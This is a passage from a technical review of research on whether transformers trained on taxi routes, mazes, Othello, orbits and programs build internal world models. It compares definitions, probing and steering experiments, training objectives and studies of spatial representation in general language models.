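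The third definition comes from Li and colleagues in their 2025 paper on the meaning of "world model". They treat the text as an observation of some world *W*, and look for a simplified description of that world inside the network:

*φ*(*W*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*W*)))

The function *α* turns the world into text, *f*₁ is the part of the network up to some layer, and *g* is a simple readout, such as a linear probe. The output of *g* has to match *φ*(*W*), a simplified description of the world, such as the taxi's current intersection.

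Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is learned if no equally simple function could extract the same description from the text. It is emergent if no equally simple function could extract it from the network's output. It is causal if it helps determine part of that output.

The encoded taxi position clearly meets the first condition, because a simple readout of the turns could not track the taxi's position through a long ride in Manhattan. It meets the second if "output" means the set of legal moves, because thousands of intersections share only 104 such sets. The teleportation experiment provides evidence that it meets the third. Li and colleagues also allow for approximate matches and for local world models, which hold only in some situations. The position code fits that description, because it is accurate on ordinary rides and less reliable on long, distant ones.

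Their definition covers representations of the current state, such as which intersection the taxi is at. They leave the effects of actions, such as where the taxi will be after it turns east, to future work, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute about the street map.

| Definition | Does the random-walk model have a world model? |
|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues: correct outputs from every state | No |
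| Shea and Williams: matching structure that the model uses | Yes, though it uses the structure unreliably on long rides |
| Li and colleagues: a simple readout of the state, with an effect on the output | Yes for the taxi's position on ordinary rides; undecided for the streets |

Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. For the random-walk model, the internal evidence counts strongly against MIT's statement that there was no accurate internal map. But the practical warning in the 2024 study still applies, because anyone reconstructing Manhattan from the model's routes would get a badly wrong map.

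Beckmann and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a study of separate capacities, such as representing streets, tracking the taxi and heading for a goal. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz had already argued for a tiered account of understanding in language models. Separating the capacities is useful here because the taxi model represents streets well but tracks the taxi less reliably. Researchers still have to say how reliable a capacity must be for a particular purpose.

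### States with the same permitted moves

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a test that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset. Many rules fit such a dataset, so the way the model extends it to new cases can reveal which states the model treats as similar.

For Othello and for a simple world with a few positions along a line, they gave every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples, recorded its labels for other sequences, and repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. They then calculated two scores:

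respecting state = probability of the same label for two sequences that lead to the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same label for two sequences that lead to different states

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it, although 99.9% of its preferred moves were legal. Its distinguishing score was lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards with different legal moves (0.625). All five types of network in the study showed this pattern in both worlds.

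Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that described its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The same search recovered the correct law from the answers of a simpler method that was given the true masses, distances and velocities. They conclude that these models behave as if they rely on heuristics specific to each task.

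The Othello scores, however, are weak evidence about what the network represents. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 for respecting state and 0.843 for distinguishing it, so training on Othello improved neither score. But after fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, the model trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained model therefore had useful information about the board that the scores did not reflect.

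Random labels may partly explain this, because similar boards are no more likely to share a label than dissimilar ones. With only 100 examples to learn from, a model would still tend to give similar boards similar labels, which would lower its distinguishing score even if its activations recorded every square accurately.

Beckmann and colleagues argue from the taxi model that grouping by legal moves can coexist with an accurate map and even make a model more robust. The stress test rates suggest how much this could matter. If position errors were spread evenly, a 60-move ride would have about 0.9 of them on average, yet only 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. The errors probably cluster in certain rides, but many must still have caused no illegal move.

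It is less clear that grouping makes the model better overall. Similar features are easier to confuse, so grouping may cause some of the errors whose effects it limits. To measure the net benefit, researchers would need to compare the model with an equally accurate one whose features are not grouped this way. No one has reported the fine-tuning test on the taxi model either. If the model also gave similar labels to intersections with the same exits, as seems likely, that would not be evidence against the map that the other experiments found.

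### A map or a collection of local rules

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell interprets such models more sceptically. She accepts that the Othello model encodes the board and uses it to choose legal moves, but she thinks a world model should also be abstract and efficient to use. She draws on a 2024 analysis by student researchers, who found neurons that seem to follow narrow rules. One neuron's rule was that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, three nearby squares change owner. Another's was that B4 is empty if its token does not appear before A4 in the text.

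Some of these rules are wrong in certain positions and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, a complicated system of circles that predicted planetary positions without describing how the planets move. She suggests that similar collections of rules could explain how transformers solve mazes and why they fail when situations are unfamiliar enough.

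The taxi model's failures on long rides fit that expectation, but the difference between a map and a collection of rules is less clear for streets than for Othello. One short rule determines which discs flip anywhere on an Othello board, so a network that learns hundreds of special cases has missed a simpler description. Manhattan's streets have regular patterns too, but no short rule determines all 9,846 connections, so even an ordinary street map has to record many local facts, such as which intersection lies east of another.

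It matters more whether the model can apply those facts on any route. In Beckmann and colleagues' steering test, an intersection feature and a single move were usually enough to activate the next intersection. They should not have been enough if the model had learned separate rules for particular sequences of turns, so the result is good evidence that it has reusable knowledge of the streets.

Mitchell's interpretation fits the goal compass better, because the compass is a rule of thumb and not a route planner. A network can combine an accurate map with such simple rules, and Li and colleagues explicitly allow for this. Their example is the Othello model, which has an internal board but also relies on fragile heuristics to predict moves.

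## How training data, objectives and time shape the representations

The accurate street map described in the last two sections comes from a single network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on four other taxi models, which differ from it in training rides, objective or size, then tracked another model during training. Their results help explain what produced the map, but most of the comparisons change more than one factor at once.

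### Efficient routes and random walks

The three models from the 2024 study look very different inside:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
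| Error when steering with the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The first row does not necessarily contradict Vafa and colleagues, whose probes recovered the taxi's position from the two efficient-route models 91% and 92% of the time, because the two studies measured different things. The 2024 figures are averages over test rides, whereas the new ones are the share of intersections that pass a 90% threshold. If a readout were right on 85% of visits to every intersection, the average would be 85% and the share would be zero. An average over rides also gives busy intersections more weight.

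Vafa and colleagues also used a different readout, a trained linear probe, while the new figures come from comparing each activation with the average activation for every intersection. On the shortest-path model, a trained probe was again over 90% accurate, far better than the comparison with averages. This model's activations therefore contain the taxi's position, but in a form that simple averages don't recover well.

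This also affects the street probes, which are unlikely to find the next intersection if they can't identify the current one. As a check, the researchers trained similar probes to identify the current intersection, again testing them on intersections left out of training. These were right 50.3% of the time on the shortest-path model, 33.2% on the noisy model and over 99% on the random-walk models. If the street probes can succeed only where the current intersection can be identified, they found the next one in about 47%, 37% and 90% of those cases, which leaves a smaller but still large gap between the models.

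Beckmann and colleagues conclude that data is probably the most important influence on these representations. They don't test why, but the rides suggest that one reason is coverage. Shortest paths have no detours, so a street that isn't on any of them never appears in the training text. A random walk eventually takes every exit, including the ones that lead away from the destination.

The other reason is that the model gains more from locating the taxi exactly when it trains on random walks. On an efficient route, the taxi often continues straight towards its destination, and the model can predict this from a rough idea of the position. In a random walk, the taxi may take any exit next. A model that confuses two intersections with different exits will give probability to streets that don't exist and too little to those that do, so next-token training penalises the confusion at almost every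 step.

The compass results fit this explanation. Both efficient-route models need direction most, and both have a usable goal compass despite their poor position codes. Their compass errors are far below the 90° expected from guessing.

Differences in model size and amount of text don't explain the contrast. The noisy model is as large as the large random-walk model and processed more text. The shortest-path model is much smaller, at 89 million parameters, but when Teoh and colleagues trained an 88-million-parameter model on the random walks, 99.7% of its intersections passed the 90% threshold.

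Like the distinction test, another measurement penalises good route planning. It counts a move as legal only if its probability is above 3%. The average activations gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 18.1% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 99.4% in the large random-walk model.

### Predicting the next activation

Changing the objective can also change what a model represents. Under ordinary next-token prediction, the last layer's vector at each position only has to predict the next token. It doesn't have to summarise the ride so far, because the model can attend to all the earlier positions and compute the necessary information at later ones.

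In November 2025, Teoh and colleagues introduced next-latent prediction, which adds a second task. A small auxiliary network receives the current vector and the next token, and predicts the next vector:

*ĥ*(*t*+1) = *h*(*t*) + *f*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*+1))

Here *h*(*t*) is the last layer's vector after token *t*, *x*(*t*+1) is the token that comes next, and *f* is a network with three layers. For a taxi, this amounts to predicting the model's own state after a turn from its state before the turn. The loss has three parts:

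loss = token loss + *λ*₁ · distance(*ĥ*, *h*) + *λ*₂ · KL(*p*(*h*), *p*(*ĥ*))

The token loss is the usual one. The distance between the predicted and real vectors behaves like a squared error when they are close and like an absolute error when they are far apart. KL measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the two vectors. In the taxi experiment, *λ*₁ was 1 and *λ*₂ was 0.1, and the auxiliary network predicted eight steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. Training treats the real vector as a fixed target because the model could otherwise make the task easier by making all its vectors alike. The auxiliary network isn't needed after training, so the finished model generates rides like any other transformer.

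The researchers prove that a model which did both tasks perfectly would have a belief state at every position, meaning a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the whole future. The argument works forwards from a single vector. *h*(*t*) gives the correct probabilities for the next token. For each possible token, *f* gives the vector that would follow, and that vector gives the correct probabilities for the token after it. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of any continuation, so

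*P*(future tokens | *h*(*t*)) = *P*(future tokens | all past tokens)

In a random walk, a sufficient summary has to include the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far, but it can include more. A vector that recorded every turn would also satisfy the theorem, and two routes to the same intersection could then produce different vectors. Any pressure to give those routes the same vector must come from the vector's limited size and the simplicity of *f*, which the proof doesn't cover.

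Teoh and colleagues compared four objectives on the random walks. Multi-token prediction adds output layers to predict several later tokens as well as the next one. Joint multi-token prediction also predicts several tokens ahead, but each prediction takes the intervening tokens into account.

| Objective | Valid rides | Compression | Effective rank | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
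| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| Next latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. If they varied equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, it would be 50. Next-latent prediction has the lowest effective rank and is best or joint best on every other measure. Multi-token prediction equals it on detours and comes close on effective rank, but doesn't improve compression. So using fewer dimensions doesn't by itself make a model treat two routes to the same place alike.

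The comparison within the table is reasonably fair, but the scores are not comparable with those of Vafa and colleagues, because Teoh and colleagues used narrower models, went through the training data six times instead of once, and limited the test routes to destinations no more than 50 moves away instead of 100. The compression score falls steeply as the destination gets farther away, so the closer destinations would raise it even for an unchanged model.

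Beckmann and colleagues later ran two of these models through the original tests:

| | Next token | Next latent |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Adversarial detours: rides ending at the goal | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Stress test: rides with no illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps where a wrong intersection feature is strongest | 0.56% | 0.24% |

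The ten-point advantage on detours has shrunk to one point, which is within sampling error if each score comes from about 1,000 rides. The internal differences are larger. The objective would be expected to produce better street probes, since the model can't predict its state after a turn east without representing where the street leads. The model also loses track of the taxi less than half as often, even though its intersection features are closer together (42.2° to the nearest neighbour, compared with 47.1°), so wider spacing is not the only way to reduce confusion between intersections.

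The steering test gives the opposite result for streets. The correct next intersection was among the top five in 39.7% of cases for the next-token model and 17.5% for the next-latent model. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes more, partly because next-latent training should encourage a model to encode streets. But that expectation is weak evidence that the model did encode them. A better reason to doubt the low steering score is the test's artificial setup, which uses a single past position.

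### Predicting several tokens ahead

In April 2026, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* examined how multi-token prediction can, as a side effect, bring together the representations of different histories that share a future. This is useful when the histories have led to the same place, but it can also teach a model steps that don't exist.

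A toy model with five states shows how. The training data contains two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. One matrix, *W*, predicts the next state, and a second, *V*, predicts the state after that:

next state = *W* · current state

state after next = *V* · *W* · current state

If training uses only the first prediction, *W* learns the steps from A to C and from B to D. If it uses both predictions, *V* learns that C and D each lead to E, so the second prediction from A improves when *W* maps A partly to D. *W* therefore learns a link from A to D that no training route contains.

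Transformers trained to navigate random graphs with 100 points showed a small version of this effect. With next-token prediction, the model gave 99.5% of its probability to legal moves. With four-token prediction, that share fell to 98.5%, and the probability of the illegal shortcuts tested rose about fourfold, though only to one in 10,000.

Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two terms to the loss. For each distance *k* from two tokens upwards, an extra layer converts the current vector *h*(*n*) into a prediction *ĥ*(*n*, *k*), and the model minimises

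token losses + 0.1 · Σ ‖*ĥ*(*n*, *k*) − *h*(*n*+*k*−1)‖² + 0.1 · Σ ‖*ĥ*(*n*, *k*) − *E*(*u*(*n*+*k*))‖²

The first new term compares the prediction with the vector the model computes after reading the real tokens in between. That vector contains information about the actual route. The second term compares the prediction with *E*(*u*(*n*+*k*)), the embedding of the token to be predicted, and prevents the shortcut that Teoh and colleagues avoided by fixing their target. In one set of models trained on artificial street networks, removing the second term raised the average similarity between vectors for different places and destinations from 0.09 to 0.68, so the model largely stopped distinguishing them. With both terms, four-token prediction on the random graph assigned 99.0% of the probability to legal moves, recovering about half of what had been lost.

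Unlike the auxiliary network in next-latent prediction, the extra layers don't receive the tokens in between. This matters little on shortest paths, because the origin and destination almost determine the route. On a random walk, the taxi could be in many different places a few turns later, and the prediction that minimises squared error would be an average of the corresponding vectors. The method might therefore work less well on random walks, which produced the best maps.

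Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and their taxi experiments have little in common:

| | Next-latent prediction | Latent semantic enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Training rides | random walks | shortest paths |
| Layers and width | 48 × 384 | 12 × 768 |
| Passes through the data | 6 | 30 |
| Compression: next-token baseline → new method | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.108 → 0.143 |
| Forced detours in the test | 75% of turns | 1% of turns |
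| Valid rides with detours: baseline → new method | 85.0% → 95.0% | 69.2% → 73.3% |

The right-hand column gives the version that predicts eight tokens. Its compression gain of 0.035 is a little over twice the standard error. Its position probe also improved, from 92.6% to 96.7%, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so a larger share of the model's distinctions between states were false.

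Changing the training data has a much larger effect than latent semantic enhancement. On the original compression test, the shortest-path model scored 0.101 and the small random-walk model 0.523, a gap about twelve times the gain from the enhancement. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and the same next-token objective, but they also differ in depth and training time.

### Narrower models and a two-dimensional workspace

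The small random-walk models have as many layers as the large one but about a quarter of its width. Teoh and colleagues chose this shape because they found that additional layers improved performance substantially and additional width hardly at all. Compared with the large model, the small one trained on next-token prediction drives better without having a clearly better map:

| | Large | Small |
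|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 88 million |
| Tokens processed in training | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Intersections decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Next intersection found by the street probes | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Steps where a wrong intersection feature is strongest | 1.52% | 0.56% |
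| Stress test: rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial detours: rides ending at the goal | 63.1% | 77.5% |

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the better driving to more reliable use of the map. After losing the taxi's position under stress, the small model recovers it within five moves 91.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the large model.

The second row of the table seriously complicates the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that longer training may explain part of the small models' advantage, and their tests of another small model during training suggest that it could explain a large part. After roughly 3 billion tokens, 87.0% of that model's stress rides had no illegal move and 59.5% of its detour rides reached the goal, both slightly below the large model's final scores. After about 20 billion tokens, the figures were 95.0% and 77.0%. The small model therefore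 gained much of its lead from additional text that the large model was not trained on.

The small models also represent the taxi's position in much later layers. The position is most readable at layer 40 in the small next-token model, compared with layer 18 in the large one. The researchers suggest that a narrower residual stream forces a model to spread the computation over more layers.

A more radical change is to give the network a workspace shaped like the environment. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, Potapov (2026) trained models on mazes of three-by-three to four-by-five squares that contain keys and treasure or rivers that carry the player along. The model is given a maze drawn in text characters and a list of moves, and has to predict the player's final position. The test mazes don't occur in the training data. Unlike the maze models in earlier sections, these models don't look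 for a route, so the task is closer to tracking the taxi or the Karel robot.

The standard transformer reads the drawing as a single line of characters. The alternative starts with a two-dimensional grid of vectors that preserves the drawing's rows and columns. After each move, the network updates the grid by having its cells attend to each other and to their earlier contents. It never receives the correct intermediate positions, so it has to learn what to store. The part of the model that writes the answer can read both the text and the grid in one version, and only the final grid in the other. Potapov also tested a transformer with extra memory cells that have no spatial arrangement.

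| Maze and number of moves | Standard | Unstructured memory | Grid and text | Grid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 with keys, 4 moves | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 4×4 with keys, 2 moves | 95.1% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 3×4 with rivers, 2 moves | 88.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |

Potapov concludes that the spatial organisation helps, since unstructured memory did not. The results suggest that forcing the model to summarise the text may also help. The grid brought little or no improvement when the model could still read the text, and most of the gain came from removing that access. A model that can't read the text directly has to store everything it needs in the grid instead of bypassing it. The experiment didn't test unstructured memory under the same restriction, so it doesn't separate the benefit of two dimensions from the benefit of a forced summary. The models also differ in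 size, and no one has probed the grid to see whether it contains the player's position.

### What changes during training

Comparing finished models shows the results of different kinds of training, while testing one model repeatedly during training shows the order in which its abilities and representations appear.

The maze models improved at solving mazes at about the same time as the mazes' layouts became readable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare the sudden improvements on unseen mazes to grokking, in which a model first fits its training examples and then, late in training, rapidly becomes able to solve new ones.

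The Karel model improved in three phases, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition. For the first half of training, it mostly repeated itself, and about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it answered every problem with nine pickMarker commands. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same while accuracy climbed above 90%.

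Semantic content, which measures how well a probe recovers the robot's situation, was erratic during the babbling phase and sometimes high. We can infer little about the model from those high scores, because a robot that only picks up markers never moves, so its position is easy to predict. The score reached its lowest point as the programs became more varied, then rose with accuracy. The strong correlation between semantic content and accuracy covers only the second half of training, so it leaves out the period when they moved independently.

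A probe's score can rise with the model's accuracy even when the probe measures something the model has no use for. In Jin and Rinard's control, which swapped the meanings of left and right, the score of the probe with one hidden layer followed accuracy about as closely (squared correlation of 0.90) as it did with the real meanings (0.89). The difference between the scores for the real and swapped meanings is more informative, and it also grew with accuracy (squared correlations of 0.61 to 0.87). But the experiments without end grids showed that much of this difference came from the prompt or from the model's choice of commands.

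The taxi run gives the most detailed record. Beckmann and colleagues measured the small model at twelve points during 300,000 updates of its weights, including these:

| Updates | Legal moves exactly right | Compass error | Position right on ≥50% of visits | Position right on ≥90% of visits | Street probes | Stress rides with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
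| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 96.6% | 40.4% | 46.2% | – |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 100% | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

The position columns give the share of intersections that pass each threshold. Legal moves and the direction to the goal became readable first, then precise position, and finally the streets. The features changed in a matching order. By 10,000 updates, 98.3% of them were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. This share later fell to 89.0%, and the angle between neighbouring features widened. The researchers infer that the model first groups intersections by their legal moves and then learns to distinguish intersections within each group.

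Position appears later than legal moves partly because of how the two are measured. The legal-move score comes from the average activation over up to 100 visits to an intersection, so mistakes on individual visits can cancel out, while the position score requires the right answer on most visits. This explains how the model could have the right legal moves for 86.8% of intersections after 1,500 updates and still make an illegal move on nearly every stress ride. With the more lenient 50% threshold, position lags by a few thousand updates instead of tens of thousands.

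Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the later abilities may build on the early ones, but the order alone can't establish this. The model may learn the easier things first, since there are only 104 sets of legal moves but more than 4,500 intersections, and the compass takes up only two dimensions. Every update also changes the whole network, so two abilities that both reduce the prediction error can improve together even if neither depends on the other. The results come from one training run, and a different random start might produce a different order.

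Editing the model at each stage of training is more informative than comparing when changes appear. Teleportation worked in most scenes for 32.6% of intersections after 1,500 updates and for 88.1% at the end, so the encoded position was already influencing some of the model's moves early in training. Researchers could test whether a better position code improved the driving by giving an early version of the model the correct position, as they did with the finished large model, and counting how many of its illegal moves disappear.

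Two other measurements from the same run show why timing alone does not establish a cause. After only 200 updates, the model scored 0.404 on compression, not far below its final 0.484, although it completed just 1.8% of stress rides without an illegal move. It reached that score by making the same wrong predictions after different routes to the same place. Between 30,000 and 300,000 updates, the share of streets for which the steering test put the correct next intersection in the top five fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, while the model's driving improved. The street probes also improved over this period, which counts against the idea that the model drove better because it was forgetting the streets.

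## Whether the findings carry over to general language models

Each network in the earlier sections learned from a single kind of text, and the researchers knew exactly what it contained. A general language model learns from books, websites and code, and a particular maze or program usually appears only in the prompt. For most such models, outsiders can't check whether the training data included the same problem or its solution, so the model may have memorized a correct answer.

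The prompt can also contain the answer a probe is meant to detect. The sentence "The cup is above the table" states the relation that a probe for spatial relations is looking for, whereas taxi text never names the intersections along a route. General models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, so part of a model's record of a maze may be in its own text, where later tokens can attend to it.

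### Mazes in the prompt

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tested four commercial models in use in 2025. The mazes came from the same software library as those of hallway and jirpy. There were 50 at each size from five-by-five to nine-by-nine, with the origin and target in opposite corners. Some prompts listed the connections, much like the maze text described earlier, and others drew the maze with characters, using # for walls. The researchers asked for either the path alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by the path.

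The table gives the percentage of paths that exactly matched the reference solution, without solved examples in the prompt:

| | 5×5 list, path only | 5×5 list, reasoning first | 5×5 drawing, reasoning first | 9×9 list, reasoning first | 9×9 drawing, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
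| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

When the models gave only a path, their most common mistake was to head for the target and ignore the walls, as jirpy often did on larger mazes. Written reasoning greatly helped three of the four models on lists, but it also makes their scores harder to compare with jirpy's, because a model that searches the maze in writing doesn't need to hold the whole layout in its activations.

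Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude from the gap between lists and drawings that the models rely on heuristics tied to one format. However, the similarity of the drawing scores suggests a shared obstacle in the format or the scoring. All four models scored between 26% and 34% on five-by-five drawings, and Gemini and GPT-5 mini got exactly the same scores without reasoning. In the paper's example drawing, each wall fills a whole square, whereas in the lists the walls lie between squares. A faithful drawing of a five-by-five maze would therefore need at least nine rows and nine columns, and the model would have to convert positions from one grid to the other. A model that understood the drawing but made a mistake in the conversion would score zero.

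Exact matching also marks some correct answers wrong, as it did for jirpy on looped mazes. The library opened about a fifth of the remaining walls, which adds roughly 3 connections to a five-by-five maze and 13 to a nine-by-nine one. Some of the drop in scores on larger mazes may therefore come from the scoring method.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of trouble with larger mazes. The researchers fine-tuned T5, a general model from 2019, on 8,000 mazes of one size. After training on five-by-five mazes, it solved 80.6% of new mazes that size but only 9.3% of nine-by-nine mazes. After training on nine-by-nine mazes, it solved 53.7% of those, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar size.

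Li, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model's answers about one maze were consistent by putting four questions about distances in a single prompt, with the last identical to the first. When the question was repeated, Gemini searched the maze again and GPT-5 mini worked out the routes again. Claude referred back to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek mostly gave just the answer. The researchers take the repeated work as a sign that models don't build up knowledge of the maze. But they asked for a rationale with every answer, and even a model with a perfect map could repeat its steps.

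Another prompt asked about the corners A, B, C and D and the centre M:

1. Is A closer to M than to B?
2. Is D closer to M than to C?
3. Is B closer to C than to M?

Overall accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%, against 50% for guessing. The models seldom reused earlier results, but neither of the distances in the last question appears in the first two. A model could combine parts of the earlier routes, but in a maze with loops the combined route might not be the shortest. A better test of coherence would check whether all of a model's answers could be true of the same maze. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode the layout without using it consistently.

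### Places and directions

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. The probes almost perfectly identified the relation in sentences like the one about the cup, but these sentences name the relation, so a probe could succeed by detecting a single word.

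The geometry is more informative. If the model represents space, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and adding "above" to "left" should give the direction for "diagonally above and left". Both were roughly true after the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, where the sums for such diagonals were off by 6° on average. In the full activation space, the sums were off by 67°, and "in front" and "behind" were nearly perpendicular. The expected geometry therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences between the activations for these sentences. The diagonal sentences also contain both of the simpler words, so a model that only added up word meanings would produce some of the same pattern.

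The researchers then added each direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. It gave the intended answer 74.3% of the time overall, with 100% for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% for "behind". The edit may only make a word such as "above" more likely, and the reported results don't include a comparison with random directions. Teleporting the taxi was a harder test, because the model had to choose a move that suited the new position. A comparable test here would move the cup and then ask about a lamp that the text had placed relative to the cup.

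*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) avoids the problem of visible answers by using prompts that name real places without giving their coordinates. Linear probes recover latitude and longitude from Llama 2's activations. The information must come from the model's weights, although nobody knows which training texts it came from.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, controlled the source of the model's geographic information by inventing a city. They placed 1,024 named points on a road grid 100 kilometres wide and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general model from 2024, on sentences that gave the distance and bearing between pairs of points but no coordinates. Given the model's activation for a point's name, a small neural-network probe located points outside the probe's training set with an average error of 1.2 kilometres,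 compared with 39 kilometres before the model's extra training. The probe could hardly have calculated the location itself, since its input came from a prompt that contained only a name.

The researchers next trained the model on shortest routes. In one version, they left 200 points out of the routes, so the distance sentences were the model's only source of information about them. The model never produced an exactly correct route between two of these points, but its routes went in nearly the right direction. Their cosine similarity with the correct direction was 0.96, compared with 0.10 for a model not trained on the distance sentences. The learned layout therefore influenced the routes, much as the taxi model's goal compass did, but was not enough to produce exactly correct ones.

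When the researchers altered one step of a correct route, the model's next choice of road was right in only 12% to 59% of cases, depending on the alteration. On unaltered routes, a probe tracked the model's position with an average error of 3 kilometres. Xia and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge of the roads is fragmented but, as with the taxi model, it may instead be losing track of its position. Probing the position after an alteration could help to decide between these explanations. The model also lost its general language abilities during the extra training, so it is more like the small specialised models than its origin as a general language model suggests.

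### A new grid that the model has to infer

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, left the models' weights alone and put a new world in the prompt. They assigned an unrelated common word to each square of a grid and gave the models a long random walk, written as a list of those words. The open models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (2025) and one of OLMo 2 (2024). The researchers measured how well the activations matched the grid with

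energy = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) · ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖² / Σ ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖²

Here *h*(*i*) is the average activation for word *i*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if words *i* and *j* are on neighbouring squares and 0 otherwise. The energy is lower when neighbours have more similar activations, and it generally fell as the walk continued.

The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when they could do so immediately. Accuracy dropped sharply when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in its own turn, a few formatting tokens later. The grid was still at least as clear in the activations, so a worse representation can't explain the drop.

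A second task gave the models a walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. Their best scores were about 40%, on four-by-four grids. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so learning the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Commercial reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, had limited success.

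Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning that a probe can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task. They infer this from the models' failures, not from editing activations. The grid could also have a simpler explanation. Each word in a random walk follows a neighbouring word, so if its activation retains traces of the previous word, the average activations of neighbouring words would become similar even if the model never worked out a layout. The maze model Terry did use its connection features, but it was trained only on mazes, where using them reduced its errors. The general models had to use a newly formed representation in a task they may never have been trained on.

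### Values that the prompt already contains

For programs, the basic question is whether a model's activations contain the results of commands as well as the commands themselves. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (September 2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha probed activations for the final values of variables in real Python programs. They ran the programs to get the correct values and focused on cases where the model answered incorrectly, to see whether its activations held the right answer.

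The result depends on what counts as guessing. Take this short program:

> a = 4; b = 7; c = 2; a = b

The final value of *a* is 7. A probe that detects only which numbers appear in the program can pick one of 4, 7 and 2 at random and be right a third of the time. If the test set contains ten possible values, guessing among all ten is right only 10% of the time. The probe would then seem to beat chance by a factor of three without any information about the program's execution.

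In the study, guessing among all possible values scored 10%, and guessing among only the values in the prompt scored about 31%. Three of the four code models passed the researchers' target of twice the 10% baseline, with probe scores 2.8 to 3.7 times that baseline. Compared with the 31% baseline, the scores were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as high, and none was clearly above it. The apparently good results are therefore about what guessing from the values in the prompt would produce.

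Two other tests support the same conclusion. In stories about objects moved between boxes, probes recovered the original contents 54% to 87% of the time but the current contents at most 29% of the time. On another set of Python problems, probes recovered the given input much better than the computed output. Each model gave only 7 to 12 wrong answers on that set, far below the 40 the researchers had required in advance, so the test can't establish that the output is absent.

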